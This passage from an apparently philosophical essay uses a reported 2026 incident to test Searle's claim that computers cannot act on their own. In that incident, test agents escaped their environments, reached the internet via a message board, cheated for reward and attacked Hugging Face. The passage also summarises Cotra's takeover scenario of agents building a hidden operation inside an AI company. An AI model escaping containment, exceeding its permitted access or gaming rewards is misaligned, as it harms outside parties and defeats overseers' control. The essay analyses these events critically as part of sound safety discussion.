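Russell's prediction about self-preservation was less accurate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes agents that volunteered for experiments at the risk of failing their own tasks. Several of these agents ended their runs early. Other agents had often pressed them to make such sacrifices, "in a very human way". Russell could reply that he expected machines to preserve themselves only when it helped with the task, and that here the group's project mattered more. But the behaviour may have more to do with how OpenAI trained these agents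 than with any general tendency of capable systems. OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned rewards and become more common during an earlier training run, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the test.

Not every agent took part in the attack. A passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that decided not to join after calling another agent's activity malicious in its reasoning. If none of the agents had real motives, this one had no real scruples either, but it still stayed out. People who want to make such systems safer can try to give them more z-scruples, dispositions that work like scruples, without first deciding whether real scruples are anything more.

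### Had people set the task?

Searle might have answered that the agents didn't do this by themselves, because people had set the task. OpenAI's staff chose a test that consists of breaking into software, reduced the safeguards and started the agents. On this view, the attack was an accident with a dangerous tool, like the losses at Knight Capital, and not a case of computers rising up.

Much of this is true, and people were also careless in ways that nobody could sensibly blame on the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant.

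The answer works less well as a defence of Searle's conclusion, because "by themselves" is ambiguous. It might mean that no person started the machine or gave it a goal. In that sense the agents didn't act by themselves, but neither would Bostrom's machine, since people told it to make paperclips. Searle's conclusion could then be true even if a machine killed everyone, so it would be much less reassuring than it sounds.

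Acting on its own might also mean that no person told the machine to do the harmful thing or knew it was happening. In that sense the agents did attack Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Searle's review considered machines that a person has programmed to kill and machines that would kill out of malice. These agents fit neither description, because their instructions didn't mention Hugging Face and they had no grudge against it.

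Searle's argument fails whether or not the agents had real motives, such as wanting to pass the test. If they did, as someone who thinks that language models have beliefs and desires might argue, he was wrong about computers. If they didn't, a machine can plan and carry out an attack on its own initiative without real motives. The records can't show which is true, since Searle would expect a machine without motives to produce the same records.

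This is weak evidence about whether AI could bring about the end of the world. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. As far as anyone can tell, they were trying to get a good mark. Cotra is much more worried. She writes that, compared with the simple cheating of six months before, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents may soon be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. One reader of her essay wondered whether "rogue agency" was the best description of a system trying very hard to complete its task.

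Cotra's forecast may well be too confident, since she describes it as her personal view and it relies on several uncertain assumptions about how capable the agents will become, what training will lead them to pursue, and how closely people will watch them. None of these assumptions depends on whether an agent's motives are real, so Searle's argument gives us no reason to think the forecast is wrong.

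The reader's suggestion doesn't make the incident less worrying either. Levine had concluded that we should worry about the evil that people do instead of about computers. But nobody at OpenAI was trying to harm Hugging Face, so a search for people with bad intentions would have found no one. The view of Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, is more useful here. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed that digital systems can't think, but said the pressing problem was what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve. In July 2026 the agents' environment included software that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and people could have closed it off without knowing whether the agents wanted anything.
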